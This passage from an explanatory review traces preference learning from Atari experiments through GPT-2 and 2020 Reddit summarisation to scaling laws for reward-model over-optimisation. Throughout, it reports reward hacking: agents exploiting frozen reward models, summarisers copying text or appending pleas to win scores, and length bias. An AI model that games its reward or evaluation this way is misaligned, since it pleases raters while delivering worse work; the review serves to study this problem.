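| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
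| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agents still scored far below the expert on most games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they never learned to come up for air, partly because the penalty for ending a game was smaller than what they gained by staying down and shooting. A comparison also doesn't convey how much better one clip is, since the answer is the same whether the two clips' rewards are 10 and 11 or 10 and 100.

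The results also depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm. Trained on synthetic comparisons without demonstrations, DQN scored about 1,600 on Enduro, while the algorithm used in 2017 had scored 0. The advantage of human raters on Enduro in 2017 therefore depended on a weakness of that algorithm.

Ibarz and colleagues repeated some of the experiments with human contractors. Human comparisons gave better results than synthetic ones only on BeamRider, and clearly worse results on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors gave wrong answers between 5% and 10% of the time, which made little difference on most games but greatly reduced performance on Montezuma's Revenge.

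Raters' attempts to encourage good habits also backfired. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized every death, which the game's score does not do, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they favored hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent could then sometimes get more reward by missing the ball, because play restarted with an easy hit. Raters had helped the Enduro agent in 2017 by rewarding progress in the same way, so this kind of help is unreliable even when raters understand the game.

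### Training on a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues then took the reward model from their most successful run on each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original on any game, even though training should have been easier with a good reward model from the beginning. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. As training went on, its predicted reward rose steeply while its true score collapsed.

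These reward models were trained on synthetic comparisons, so mistaken raters could not have caused the failure. The models had also worked well for the agents they were trained alongside. Their predictions of when a reward occurs were often slightly off, and the new agents learned to collect these mistimed rewards in ways the earlier comparisons had not ruled out. When feedback continued during training, the same errors lowered the true score only temporarily, until new comparisons corrected them. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen, and concluded that continued human feedback is an effective safeguard in Atari games.

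They also dropped the ensemble of reward models, since choosing questions by disagreement slowed the updates and was no better than choosing at random. Later researchers returned to ensembles to make the reward harder to exploit. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), ensembles help when the policy's outputs move away from the reward model's training data, but exploitable errors remain.

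Researchers still use the basic method on games and robots. *PrefO2O* (2026) adds up predicted rewards over short segments of robot behaviour and fits them with the same Bradley-Terry formula. *OPRIDE* (2026) starts from recorded behaviour and chooses which parts people should compare. It outperformed the other methods tested on five Atari games with 15 human raters. Over-optimisation is again a concern because all the behaviour is recorded before training starts. To limit this, *OPRIDE* gives less weight to distant rewards where the reward estimates are uncertain.

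For language models, the evidence on updating the reward model is mixed. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds in which researchers collect new feedback, refit the reward model and train the policy again. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from one round to the next, but the gains became smaller. A policy that was already over-optimised often failed to recover when the next round continued from it. Restarting from the original model was more reliable but limited how far the policy could improve.

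*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found a less favourable result in clinical counselling and creative writing. Retraining the reward model on the exploits the policy had found did not stop the policy from exploiting it. The old and new reward models predicted preferences in the test data with 78.5% and 78.6% accuracy, so test accuracy did not reveal the problem. Adding separate penalties for the exploits during training worked better, but a penalty can only be added after the unwanted behaviour has appeared in the policy's answers.

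## The 2019 experiments on GPT-2

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method of the Atari experiments to OpenAI's language model GPT-2. They trained it to continue stories in a given style and to write summaries, using a reward model fitted to people's choices. Their work also built on several years of research that used reinforcement learning to train programs that write text, usually with a reward computed by a formula.

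### Rewards from a formula

Programs that translate or summarise usually learn to predict the next word of texts that people wrote. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) pointed out two mismatches between this training and how people use and evaluate the programs. In training, the program always continues a correct text, but in use it continues its own, so one wrong word can lead to a situation that never came up in training, and errors accumulate. Training also corrects single words, whereas researchers evaluate the finished text.

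For that evaluation they mostly used BLEU for translations and ROUGE for summaries. Both count the words and short phrases that the output shares with a *reference*, a version that a person wrote. The simplest form of ROUGE is the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. If the reference headline is "storm closes northern ports", the headline "ports in the north shut by storm" contains two of the four words and scores 50%, while the jumble "northern storm ports closes" contains all four and scores 100%.

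Reinforcement learning needs only a number for the finished text, so it can use BLEU or ROUGE directly as the reward. But it cannot start from a random policy, because with about 10,000 words to choose from at every step, such a policy almost never produces anything worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues never got training from a random policy to work. Instead, they first trained the network to predict the next word, then had it generate the last two or three words of each text by itself, and gradually extended this to the whole text. Their method raised the ROUGE score for headlines from 13.0 to 16.2 and the BLEU score for translations from 17.7 to 20.7.

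The gains depended on the measure used in training. Without reinforcement learning, Ranzato and colleagues' headline-writing model had a BLEU score of 8.2. Training it on BLEU raised the score to 9.3, but training it on ROUGE lowered it to 5.8.

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained the same network to summarise news articles in three ways: by imitating reference summaries, by reinforcement learning on ROUGE, and by a mixture of the two. For 100 articles, five people then rated each summary from 1 to 10.

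| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The summaries with the highest ROUGE score were the hardest to read. One of them, about a motor race, broke down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ended with the separate words "In" and "And". It still scored 50, against 42 for imitation and 44 for the mixture, because most of these fragments also occur in the reference. When Paulus and colleagues used a form of ROUGE that counts pairs of neighbouring words, the summaries almost always reached the maximum length and often stopped in mid-sentence.

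Training purely by reinforcement learning was known to produce summaries that could be hard to read, and *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left one such earlier model out of its comparison for this reason. Mixing reinforcement learning with supervised training worked better because the network kept training on ordinary sentences while it learned to score well. This method still needed a reference summary for every article, and the reward was still ROUGE.

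### Human ratings in translation

Researchers could avoid the faults of BLEU by using human ratings as the reward. An early attempt used 148,000 five-star ratings that users of an online shop gave to translated product titles, with disappointing results. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) suspected that these ratings were too unreliable, and collected a much smaller set more carefully.

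Kreutzer and colleagues had sixteen university students rate 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks one by one on a five-point scale, and another fourteen compare them in pairs. Agreement between students was about the same for both tasks, at 0.23 and 0.24 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Some students were stricter than others, and after the researchers corrected for each student's average and spread, agreement on the five-point scale rose to 0.28. Students who compared pairs were more consistent with their own earlier answers, but with so few students the difference could have been due to chance.

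Kreutzer and colleagues then fitted one reward model to the ratings and used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit another to the comparisons. Training the translation system with the ratings model raised its BLEU score from 27.0 to 28.1, and training it with the comparison model raised the score to 27.8. Using the 800 ratings directly, without a reward model, gave 27.5. The reward model helped because it could score translations that no student had seen.

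These gains are weaker evidence for human feedback than they appear. Kreutzer and colleagues drew about 80% of the reward models' training batches from 90,000 other translations scored with BLEU, to keep the models from overfitting to so few human judgements. They also measured the final result with BLEU and similar formulas, and did not check whether readers preferred the new translations.

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) worked on news summaries at the same time as Ziegler and colleagues. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, they also learned a reward from human evaluations and trained a summariser on it. Ziegler and colleagues write that Böhm's group examined the summaries and reward in more detail, while their own experiments covered more tasks and used larger language models and more data.

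### A penalty for drifting away

A reward covers only part of what makes a text good, whether it comes from a formula or from people. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) encountered this problem with melodies in *Sequence Tutor*. Their network, trained on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, wrote dull tunes in which 63% of the notes belonged to an excessively repeated stretch. They therefore turned some rules from a composition textbook into rewards, such as a bonus for staying in key and a penalty of 100 points for repeating a note too often.

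A tune can follow all of these rules and still sound bad. Jaques and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the original network and reduced the reward by the new network's KL divergence from that copy. The new network could then get better at following the rules only as long as its tunes stayed fairly likely under the original, which had learned from real songs. Excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners rated the new melodies significantly higher than the original network's. When the researchers trained a network on the rules alone, its notes became about as unlikely under the frozen copy as notes picked at random.

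In a second experiment, the network generated chemical formulas for possible drugs. It could exploit the reward by generating very long chains of carbon atoms, so Jaques and colleagues had to add penalties for this. Even then, it tended to generate simple molecules with a lot of carbon, partly because carbon was very common in the original network's training data. A KL penalty discourages outputs that are unlikely under the original model, but it offers little protection against an exploit to which that model already assigns high probability.

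Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used the penalty to train a chatbot on recorded conversations. The rewards came from signs of enjoyment, such as cheerful replies and long conversations. A program that learns only from recordings cannot test new replies on people, so it tends to overestimate the rewards for replies that the recordings don't contain. The penalty pushes it back towards replies that are likely under a model of ordinary dialogue. A reward model has a similar weakness, since its scores are reliable only for texts like those that raters have judged.

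### From four choices to a reward

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million adjustable weights. For each story excerpt or article $x$, the model wrote four answers and a rater picked the best. Reading an article takes much longer than reading a summary, so with four summaries instead of two the researchers got more out of each reading. The loss extends the Bradley-Terry formula to four options, where $y_b$ is the answer the rater picked:

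$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,\,y_i)}}$$

If the four scores are equal, each answer has a predicted chance of 25%. If one answer scores 1 and the others 0, its chance rises to 48%.

An earlier version of the project had asked raters for scores from 1 to 10, but the raters' standards differed and drifted as the policy changed. When most scores were 7 or 8, a careless rater could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Kreutzer and colleagues had found scores easier to learn from than comparisons, but their raters were students who judged a fixed set of translations and never saw the system improve.

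The reward model started as a copy of GPT-2, so it had already learned something about language before it was trained on human choices. Ziegler and colleagues had hoped to use a single network as both policy and reward model. This failed because the policy trained on 2 million texts, while the reward model had at most 60,000 human choices and would have overfit if trained for as long. They also rescaled the reward model's scores so that texts generated by GPT-2 had a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

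PPO then trained the policy on the score minus a KL penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\,|\,x)}{\rho(y\,|\,x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\rho$ is the original GPT-2, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. One answer scores 2.0 and has a log ratio of 8, so the policy is about 3,000 times as likely as GPT-2 to write it. Its reward is 2.0 − 0.8, or 1.2. Another answer scores 2.4 but has a log ratio of 15, so the policy is about 3.3 million times as likely as GPT-2 to write it. Its reward is 2.4 − 1.5, or 0.9, so training favours the first answer even though the reward model gives the second a higher score.

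The log ratio of a text is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so small changes to each token's probability produce these large factors. In a summary of 75 tokens, a log ratio of 15 means that each token is on average about 1.2 times as likely as before.

The choice of $\beta$ can change which answer gets the higher reward. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries. With 0.03, the rewards in the example become 1.76 and 1.95, so the second answer gets the higher reward. For the style tasks, they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, because repeated runs with the same $\beta$ could end with quite different KL divergences from GPT-2. The best policy under such a penalty has an exact formula, which later methods use to avoid reinforcement learning.

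### Text without the penalty

The researchers first tested the method on a reward they could compute, replacing the raters with a program trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Training on 20,000 to 60,000 simulated choices produced a policy almost as good as one trained directly on the program's scores.

They also trained a policy on these scores without the KL penalty. In the published samples, it continued three different story excerpts with the same words: "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The review program gave such text a 99.97% chance of being positive. It had been trained on real reviews, in which words like "easily" probably do go with satisfaction, and not on text like this. When they added a bonus for varied output, the words changed but still did not form sentences.

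In the style tasks, the penalty was also part of the goal, because Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

### Cheerful and descriptive stories

In one style task, raters picked the most "positive and happy" continuation of a passage from a novel, and in the other they picked the most "vividly descriptive" one. Each continuation was about a sentence long. The table shows how often a majority of three raters preferred the policy trained on 5,000 choices. The researchers collected all of these choices before training began, using continuations generated by the original GPT-2.

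| Policy trained on 5,000 choices, compared with | Positive | Descriptive |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 88% | 86% |
| Policy trained on the review program | 77% | not tested |
| Policy trained on 20,000 choices | 48% | 47% |
| Policy trained on 5,000 choices gathered during training | 50% | 48% |

In one passage, three people walk up to a senior constable at a police station. The original GPT-2 continued with an ordinary exchange of greetings, while the trained policy had the constable smile and stand up, pleased to see them. The policy trained on the review program was also cheerful but sometimes wrote like a satisfied customer. For example, after a passage about a fire and a tense stand-off, one of its characters said, "I love this whole room."

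Using four times as many of the raters' choices or collecting fresh feedback during training made almost no difference. GPT-2 had already been trained on a lot of cheerful and descriptive prose, so the reward model probably had to learn only which of several familiar styles the raters wanted. Short texts also leave little room for hidden faults, and people can easily tell whether a sentence is cheerful.

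### The reversed sign

During the work on positive continuations, a code change introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write what raters liked least. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language.

The instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when it was cheerful. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when continuing an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggested giving every rater a way to stop the process, like the cord that Toyota workers can pull to halt the assembly line.

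Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output". The reward model had learned well enough what raters disliked, and the KL penalty had kept the text fluent. Neither could reveal that the goal was reversed, because a KL penalty keeps text fluent whether the goal is good or bad.

### Summaries that copied

For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and posts from Reddit. Reddit users often add a short summary to their posts after "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and these summaries served as references. To prompt a summary, the researchers put "TL;DR:" at the end of each text and let the model continue for up to 75 tokens.

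The researchers collected 60,000 choices from raters for each kind of text, and kept adding new summaries for raters to compare as the policy changed. For comparison, they also trained GPT-2 to imitate the reference summaries, and included a method that copies the first three sentences of the text. The table shows how often a majority of three raters preferred the policy trained on 60,000 choices.

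| Policy trained on 60,000 choices, compared with | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate references | 97% | 80% |
| Imitation followed by 60,000 choices | 80% | 74% |
| Human-written references | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

Strangely, the policy beat human writers 96% of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the post. The researchers found that it was mostly copying. It took 98% of the sentences in its news summaries whole from the article, and 71% of those in its Reddit summaries whole from the post. The policy that had first learned to imitate reference summaries copied far less, at 30% for news and 6% for Reddit.

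The copying was somewhat selective. The policy began 28% of its Reddit summaries with the first three words of the post, but only 0.2% when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". But the original GPT-2 also skipped these openings, so the policy may not have learned this from the raters' choices.

Raters much preferred the policy to the one trained only on imitation, but it scored lower on ROUGE. Paulus and colleagues had found the opposite, a high ROUGE score with poor ratings from people. It was less clear in the GPT-2 experiments that the raters were right.

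### Two explanations for the copying

The first explanation Ziegler and colleagues considered was that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They had told raters to mark down inaccurate summaries but had not mentioned copying. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied, and those summaries were usually accurate, so raters picked them and training made copying more common. The KL penalty did little to prevent this because GPT-2 already copied sometimes.

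To check accuracy, the researchers read 30 summaries of each kind themselves and counted those that made no claim without support in the text.

| Model | Accurate Reddit summaries | Accurate news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Imitation of references | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitation followed by 60,000 choices | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| 60,000 choices only | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

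The models that paraphrased often swapped names or joined parts of different sentences into something false. A careful rater would also choose a copied sentence over a fluent but false one. If this explanation is right, the raters did their job, and the problem was the instructions and GPT-2's weakness at paraphrasing.

But this cannot be the whole explanation, because raters also preferred copied text to the human-written references. They chose the first three sentences of the source over the reference 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news. The news result is a fairer test because some of the Reddit references were poor. One long post about a musician ended with the summary "Emma music gud yes very love magic".

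Ziegler and colleagues therefore suspected that many raters were taking a shortcut by mainly looking for copied sentences. Checking a paraphrase for accuracy means reading the whole article and comparing the claims one by one. A copied sentence takes seconds to recognise and is almost certainly accurate, so raters who looked for copying could work much faster. The reward model would then learn to give copying high scores.

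Both explanations can be true at once, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. Agreement among the raters is slightly more consistent with the shortcut explanation. For each task, the researchers had two of their own group answer 100 questions that five raters had already answered. The figures are the chance that two people picked the same answer out of four.

| Who chose | Positive stories | Reddit summaries |
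|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

Raters agreed with the researchers at least as often as with each other on stories, but less often than with each other on summaries. The difference on summaries would make sense if many raters followed a rule that the researchers didn't use. This is only weak evidence, because the sample was small and the figures for researchers and raters have a margin of error of about 5 points.

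Ziegler and colleagues published agreement figures, so *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) was too harsh on them when it objected that nobody had evaluated how reliable the comparisons in this line of work were. But unlike Kreutzer and colleagues before them, Ziegler and colleagues did not test whether a rater would give the same answer to the same question twice.

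The win rates have a related weakness because raters from the same company, Scale AI, supplied the training data and judged the results. A policy that had learned to please them through a shortcut would also do well in the evaluation. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" and published samples so readers could judge for themselves.

### The cost of continuous feedback

As in the Atari experiments, feedback during training seemed to help with summaries. The researchers compared two policies trained on 60,000 choices each, one with choices gathered throughout training and the other with choices gathered beforehand. Raters preferred the first policy 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news. However, the researchers could repeat few runs, and some of their other results suggest a lot of noise. On Reddit posts, for example, the policy trained on 60,000 choices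 beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time.

Continuous feedback also made the experiments hard to run. The program refitted the reward model 19 times during training and paused whenever raters fell behind. Collecting answers, fitting the reward model and training the policy all ran in one system, so a bug in any part could ruin the whole run. The researchers often had to switch off continuous feedback to find a bug.

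The worst effect was on the quality of the answers. Scale AI tested its freelancers by mixing in questions to which several trusted raters had given the same answer. These test questions used texts from the original GPT-2. As the policy changed, its texts became less like those in the test questions, so the tests became a poorer measure of how carefully freelancers judged the new texts. Because answers also had to come back quickly, the system might already have trained the reward model on some of a poor rater's answers by the time it recognised the problem. Ziegler and colleagues blamed this arrangement for their failure to notice and penalise the shortcut.

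The researchers decided to collect feedback in batches. Raters would judge a batch of texts, the researchers would check the answers and fit the reward model, and the policy would train against that frozen model before the next batch. Batching gives less protection against the policy exploiting the reward model, a problem Ibarz and colleagues had found to be severe with a frozen reward model in several Atari games. But it gives the researchers time to check the raters' work.

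### What raters can check quickly

More time for checking helps only if the researchers can tell a good answer from a bad one, which is difficult when the task is ambiguous. One summary may be accurate but leave out the main point, while another covers everything but gets a name wrong. Honest raters can weigh these faults differently, and even the researchers agreed on the best of four summaries only 61% of the time. A rater who disagrees with them may be careless or may have different priorities.

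Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking raters to describe a problem with a summary or to correct it. Raters who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that each fault is real. When OpenAI researchers returned to Reddit summaries in 2020, they still asked raters to compare summaries, but worked more closely with them.

Better supervision can discourage a particular shortcut once someone has recognised it, but the slower judgement still takes just as much effort. In the 2017 robot hand experiment, raters couldn't see the fault from their camera angle. The 2019 raters had the whole article, but checking a summary against it still took more effort than recognising a copied sentence. When one quality of a text is quick to check and another is slow, raters are likely to reward the quick one, and a policy trained on their choices will learn to produce text with that quality.

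## Summarising Reddit posts in 2020 and the limits of a learned reward

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts, and raters usually preferred the results to the posters' own summaries. The researchers kept the basic method of the GPT-2 experiments but started from models that could already summarise and supervised the raters much more closely. They also found that optimising a policy too strongly against its reward model makes its summaries worse, an effect that later researchers described with a formula.

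### Training the policies and the raters

Stiennon and colleagues used models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights, built to the same design as GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. They first trained each model to imitate the summaries in 123,169 Reddit posts, about two thirds of which dealt with relationships. Both the policy and the reward model started from this supervised model, and the KL penalty measured how far the policy had moved from it.

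The researchers collected comparisons in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended. Each batch included summaries from the current policy, earlier policies and the posts' authors, and the researchers trained each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

New raters first practised on shared examples, and for some of these the researchers gave their own choice of summary and the reasons for it. Before reading a post, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant, because ambiguities are easier to miss once you know the story. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements in video calls and dismissed the weakest raters. They paid raters by the hour so that rushing earned nothing extra.

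When comparing summaries from the supervised 1.3-billion-parameter model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Chance agreement is 50%. Researchers who had discussed a comparison beforehand agreed about 95% of the time, so discussion could probably have settled many of the disagreements. In the training data, taking the majority answer of three raters would have raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the researchers usually asked only one rater to collect more comparisons.

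The new policies copied much less than those of 2019. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries, 46% of neighbouring word pairs also appeared in the same order in the post, compared with 49% for the supervised model and 61% for the base model. Better supervision of raters may not be the only reason copying fell, since starting from a model trained by imitation had already reduced it in the GPT-2 experiments.

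### Results on Reddit and news

Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the Reddit posters' own in 61% of comparisons, and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's in about 70%. A supervised model ten times the size of the smaller policy won only 43%.

Part of this advantage came from length. The policies had learned to write longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues therefore fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice from which policy wrote each summary and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. When they set the lengths equal in the formula, the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's win rate fell to about 65%. Length explained about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

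Raters spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, but the researchers could not afford to have them spend as long writing good summaries for a supervised model to imitate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that comparing summaries is a better use of raters' time than writing them.

The policies also summarised news articles well, although they had trained only on Reddit posts. Raters scored these summaries from 1 to 7.

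| Source of the news summary | Average length (characters) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7-billion model, imitation of Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7-billion model, feedback on Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7-billion model, imitation of news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human-written references | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

As in 2019, raters preferred the first three sentences of the news article to the human-written reference summaries. This time, Stiennon and colleagues checked why. Among 143 pairs, they found 20 in which the first three sentences scored at least 3 points higher. In 13 of these, the reference left out a key point, often because its writer expected readers to have seen the headline, and in 10 it contained information that was not in the article. They concluded that the raters' judgements were reasonable. The 2019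 raters may have preferred copied news text for the same reasons, which weakens the evidence that they were taking a shortcut.

### Loosening the KL penalty

Stiennon and colleagues then tested how far they could optimise a policy against a reward model before the model's scores became useless. They trained policies against an earlier version of the 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked raters to compare the results with the Reddit posters' own summaries. As the penalty became weaker, the predicted win rate kept rising, but the actual win rate rose at first and then fell, so higher scores eventually went with worse summaries.

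Small changes in the penalty's strength $\beta$ had large effects on the KL divergence. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.07 raised the divergence from 3.8 to 9.4, and lowering it further to 0.05 raised the divergence to 19. The final policies had divergences of 14 and 18. At a divergence of 18, each token of a 48-token summary is on average about 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the supervised model.

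The published examples of over-optimised summaries came from a policy with a divergence of 250, or a factor of about 180 per token. When a man wrote that he wanted to learn gymnastics, its summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Most examples ended with a plea such as "pls halp". The summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, unlike the text that GPT-2 wrote without a penalty.

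A test of the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model suggests where the pleas came from. The researchers took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, which don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the posters' own summaries. The reward model scored the version with the question higher 66% of the time. Many of the other posts do ask for advice, so the model had probably learned to reward such questions in general. The 6.7-billion-parameter reward model made this mistake only about 25% of the time.

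The word-overlap measure ROUGE was even easier to over-optimise than the reward models. To compare them, the researchers used *best-of-n sampling*, in which the supervised model writes $n$ summaries and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Quality peaked at a smaller $n$ and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward models.

### A formula for over-optimisation

Measuring such curves precisely with human raters would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights. They used it to label pairs of answers to general instructions, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy and measured the true quality of its answers with the gold model.

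They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling, it has an exact formula. Let $u$ be the share of the initial policy's answers that score below a given answer. Best-of-n sampling makes that answer $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen answers gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

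Choosing the best of 8 answers gives a divergence of 1.2, and the best of 60,000 gives about 10. Gao and colleagues wrote $d$ for the square root of the divergence and found that two simple formulas fit the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The initial policy has a score of 0. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly they turn into losses (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty). Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ for best-of-n sampling:

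| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 49 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |

The score peaks at $d = 5$, and at $d = 10$ the answers are no better than the initial policy's. With these illustrative values, reaching the peak is impractical because it would require choosing the best of about 200 billion answers. If $\beta$ doubles to 0.2, the peak moves to $d = 2.5$, or the best of about 1,400, and its height halves to 1.25. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1,000$ and then used it to predict results up to 60,000, which is a stronger test than fitting a curve to results they already had.

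In reinforcement learning, the logarithm makes the decline more gradual. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at about $d = 4.5$ and returns to zero at about 12. Reinforcement learning also needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and those changes also add to the divergence, so it is a poor measure for comparing training methods.

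Larger proxy reward models had a lower $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but training on 8,000 different ones did. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

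Adding a KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, much as ending training sooner would have. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Some of the gold model's scores were also questionable. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 described a tornado and scored −0.34, a clear case of over-optimisation. But the top answer out of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55, higher than the sponge. The curves show how far a proxy departs from another reward model, and people might have judged some answers differently.

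### The square root and the amount of data

The early part of both curves rises roughly in proportion to $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. To see why, suppose the true rewards of a policy's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Raising the average by $\sigma$ then takes a divergence of at least 0.5, raising it by $2\sigma$ takes at least 2, and raising it by $3\sigma$ takes at least 4.5. The minimum divergence grows with the square of the gain, so the largest possible gain is proportional to $d$.

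Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If $K$ is the KL divergence a policy may use, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, then

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. A policy can at best pick the best of these, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly with more draws. With $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 38%. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

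The proof assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, but real reward models generalise to new texts. Aouad and colleagues therefore also tested the formula experimentally, using a gold model with 70 billion weights, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and fit better than the alternatives they tried.

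These limits explain why gains slow down, but not why answers get worse. Gao and colleagues first considered random error in the proxy. If true quality and error follow bell curves with equal spread, an answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point above average in true quality, but true quality still rises with the score. For quality to fall, the error must become worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues gave length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. They had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

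### Length bias

Stiennon and colleagues had already measured this bias in their own reward models. They asked raters to improve summaries with small edits and then had other raters judge the results. When an edit made the summary longer, the raters preferred the edited version about 89% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher about as often. When an edit made the summary shorter, the raters preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66% of the time (the paper's main text gives 63%).

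The bias also appears in reward models for chatbots. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) describes a reward model trained on comparisons of chatbot answers. Across 4,000 answers, the model's scores rose strongly with length. Singhal (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used length alone as the reward and reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised models in three settings. Much of a reward model's apparent benefit could therefore come from favouring longer answers.

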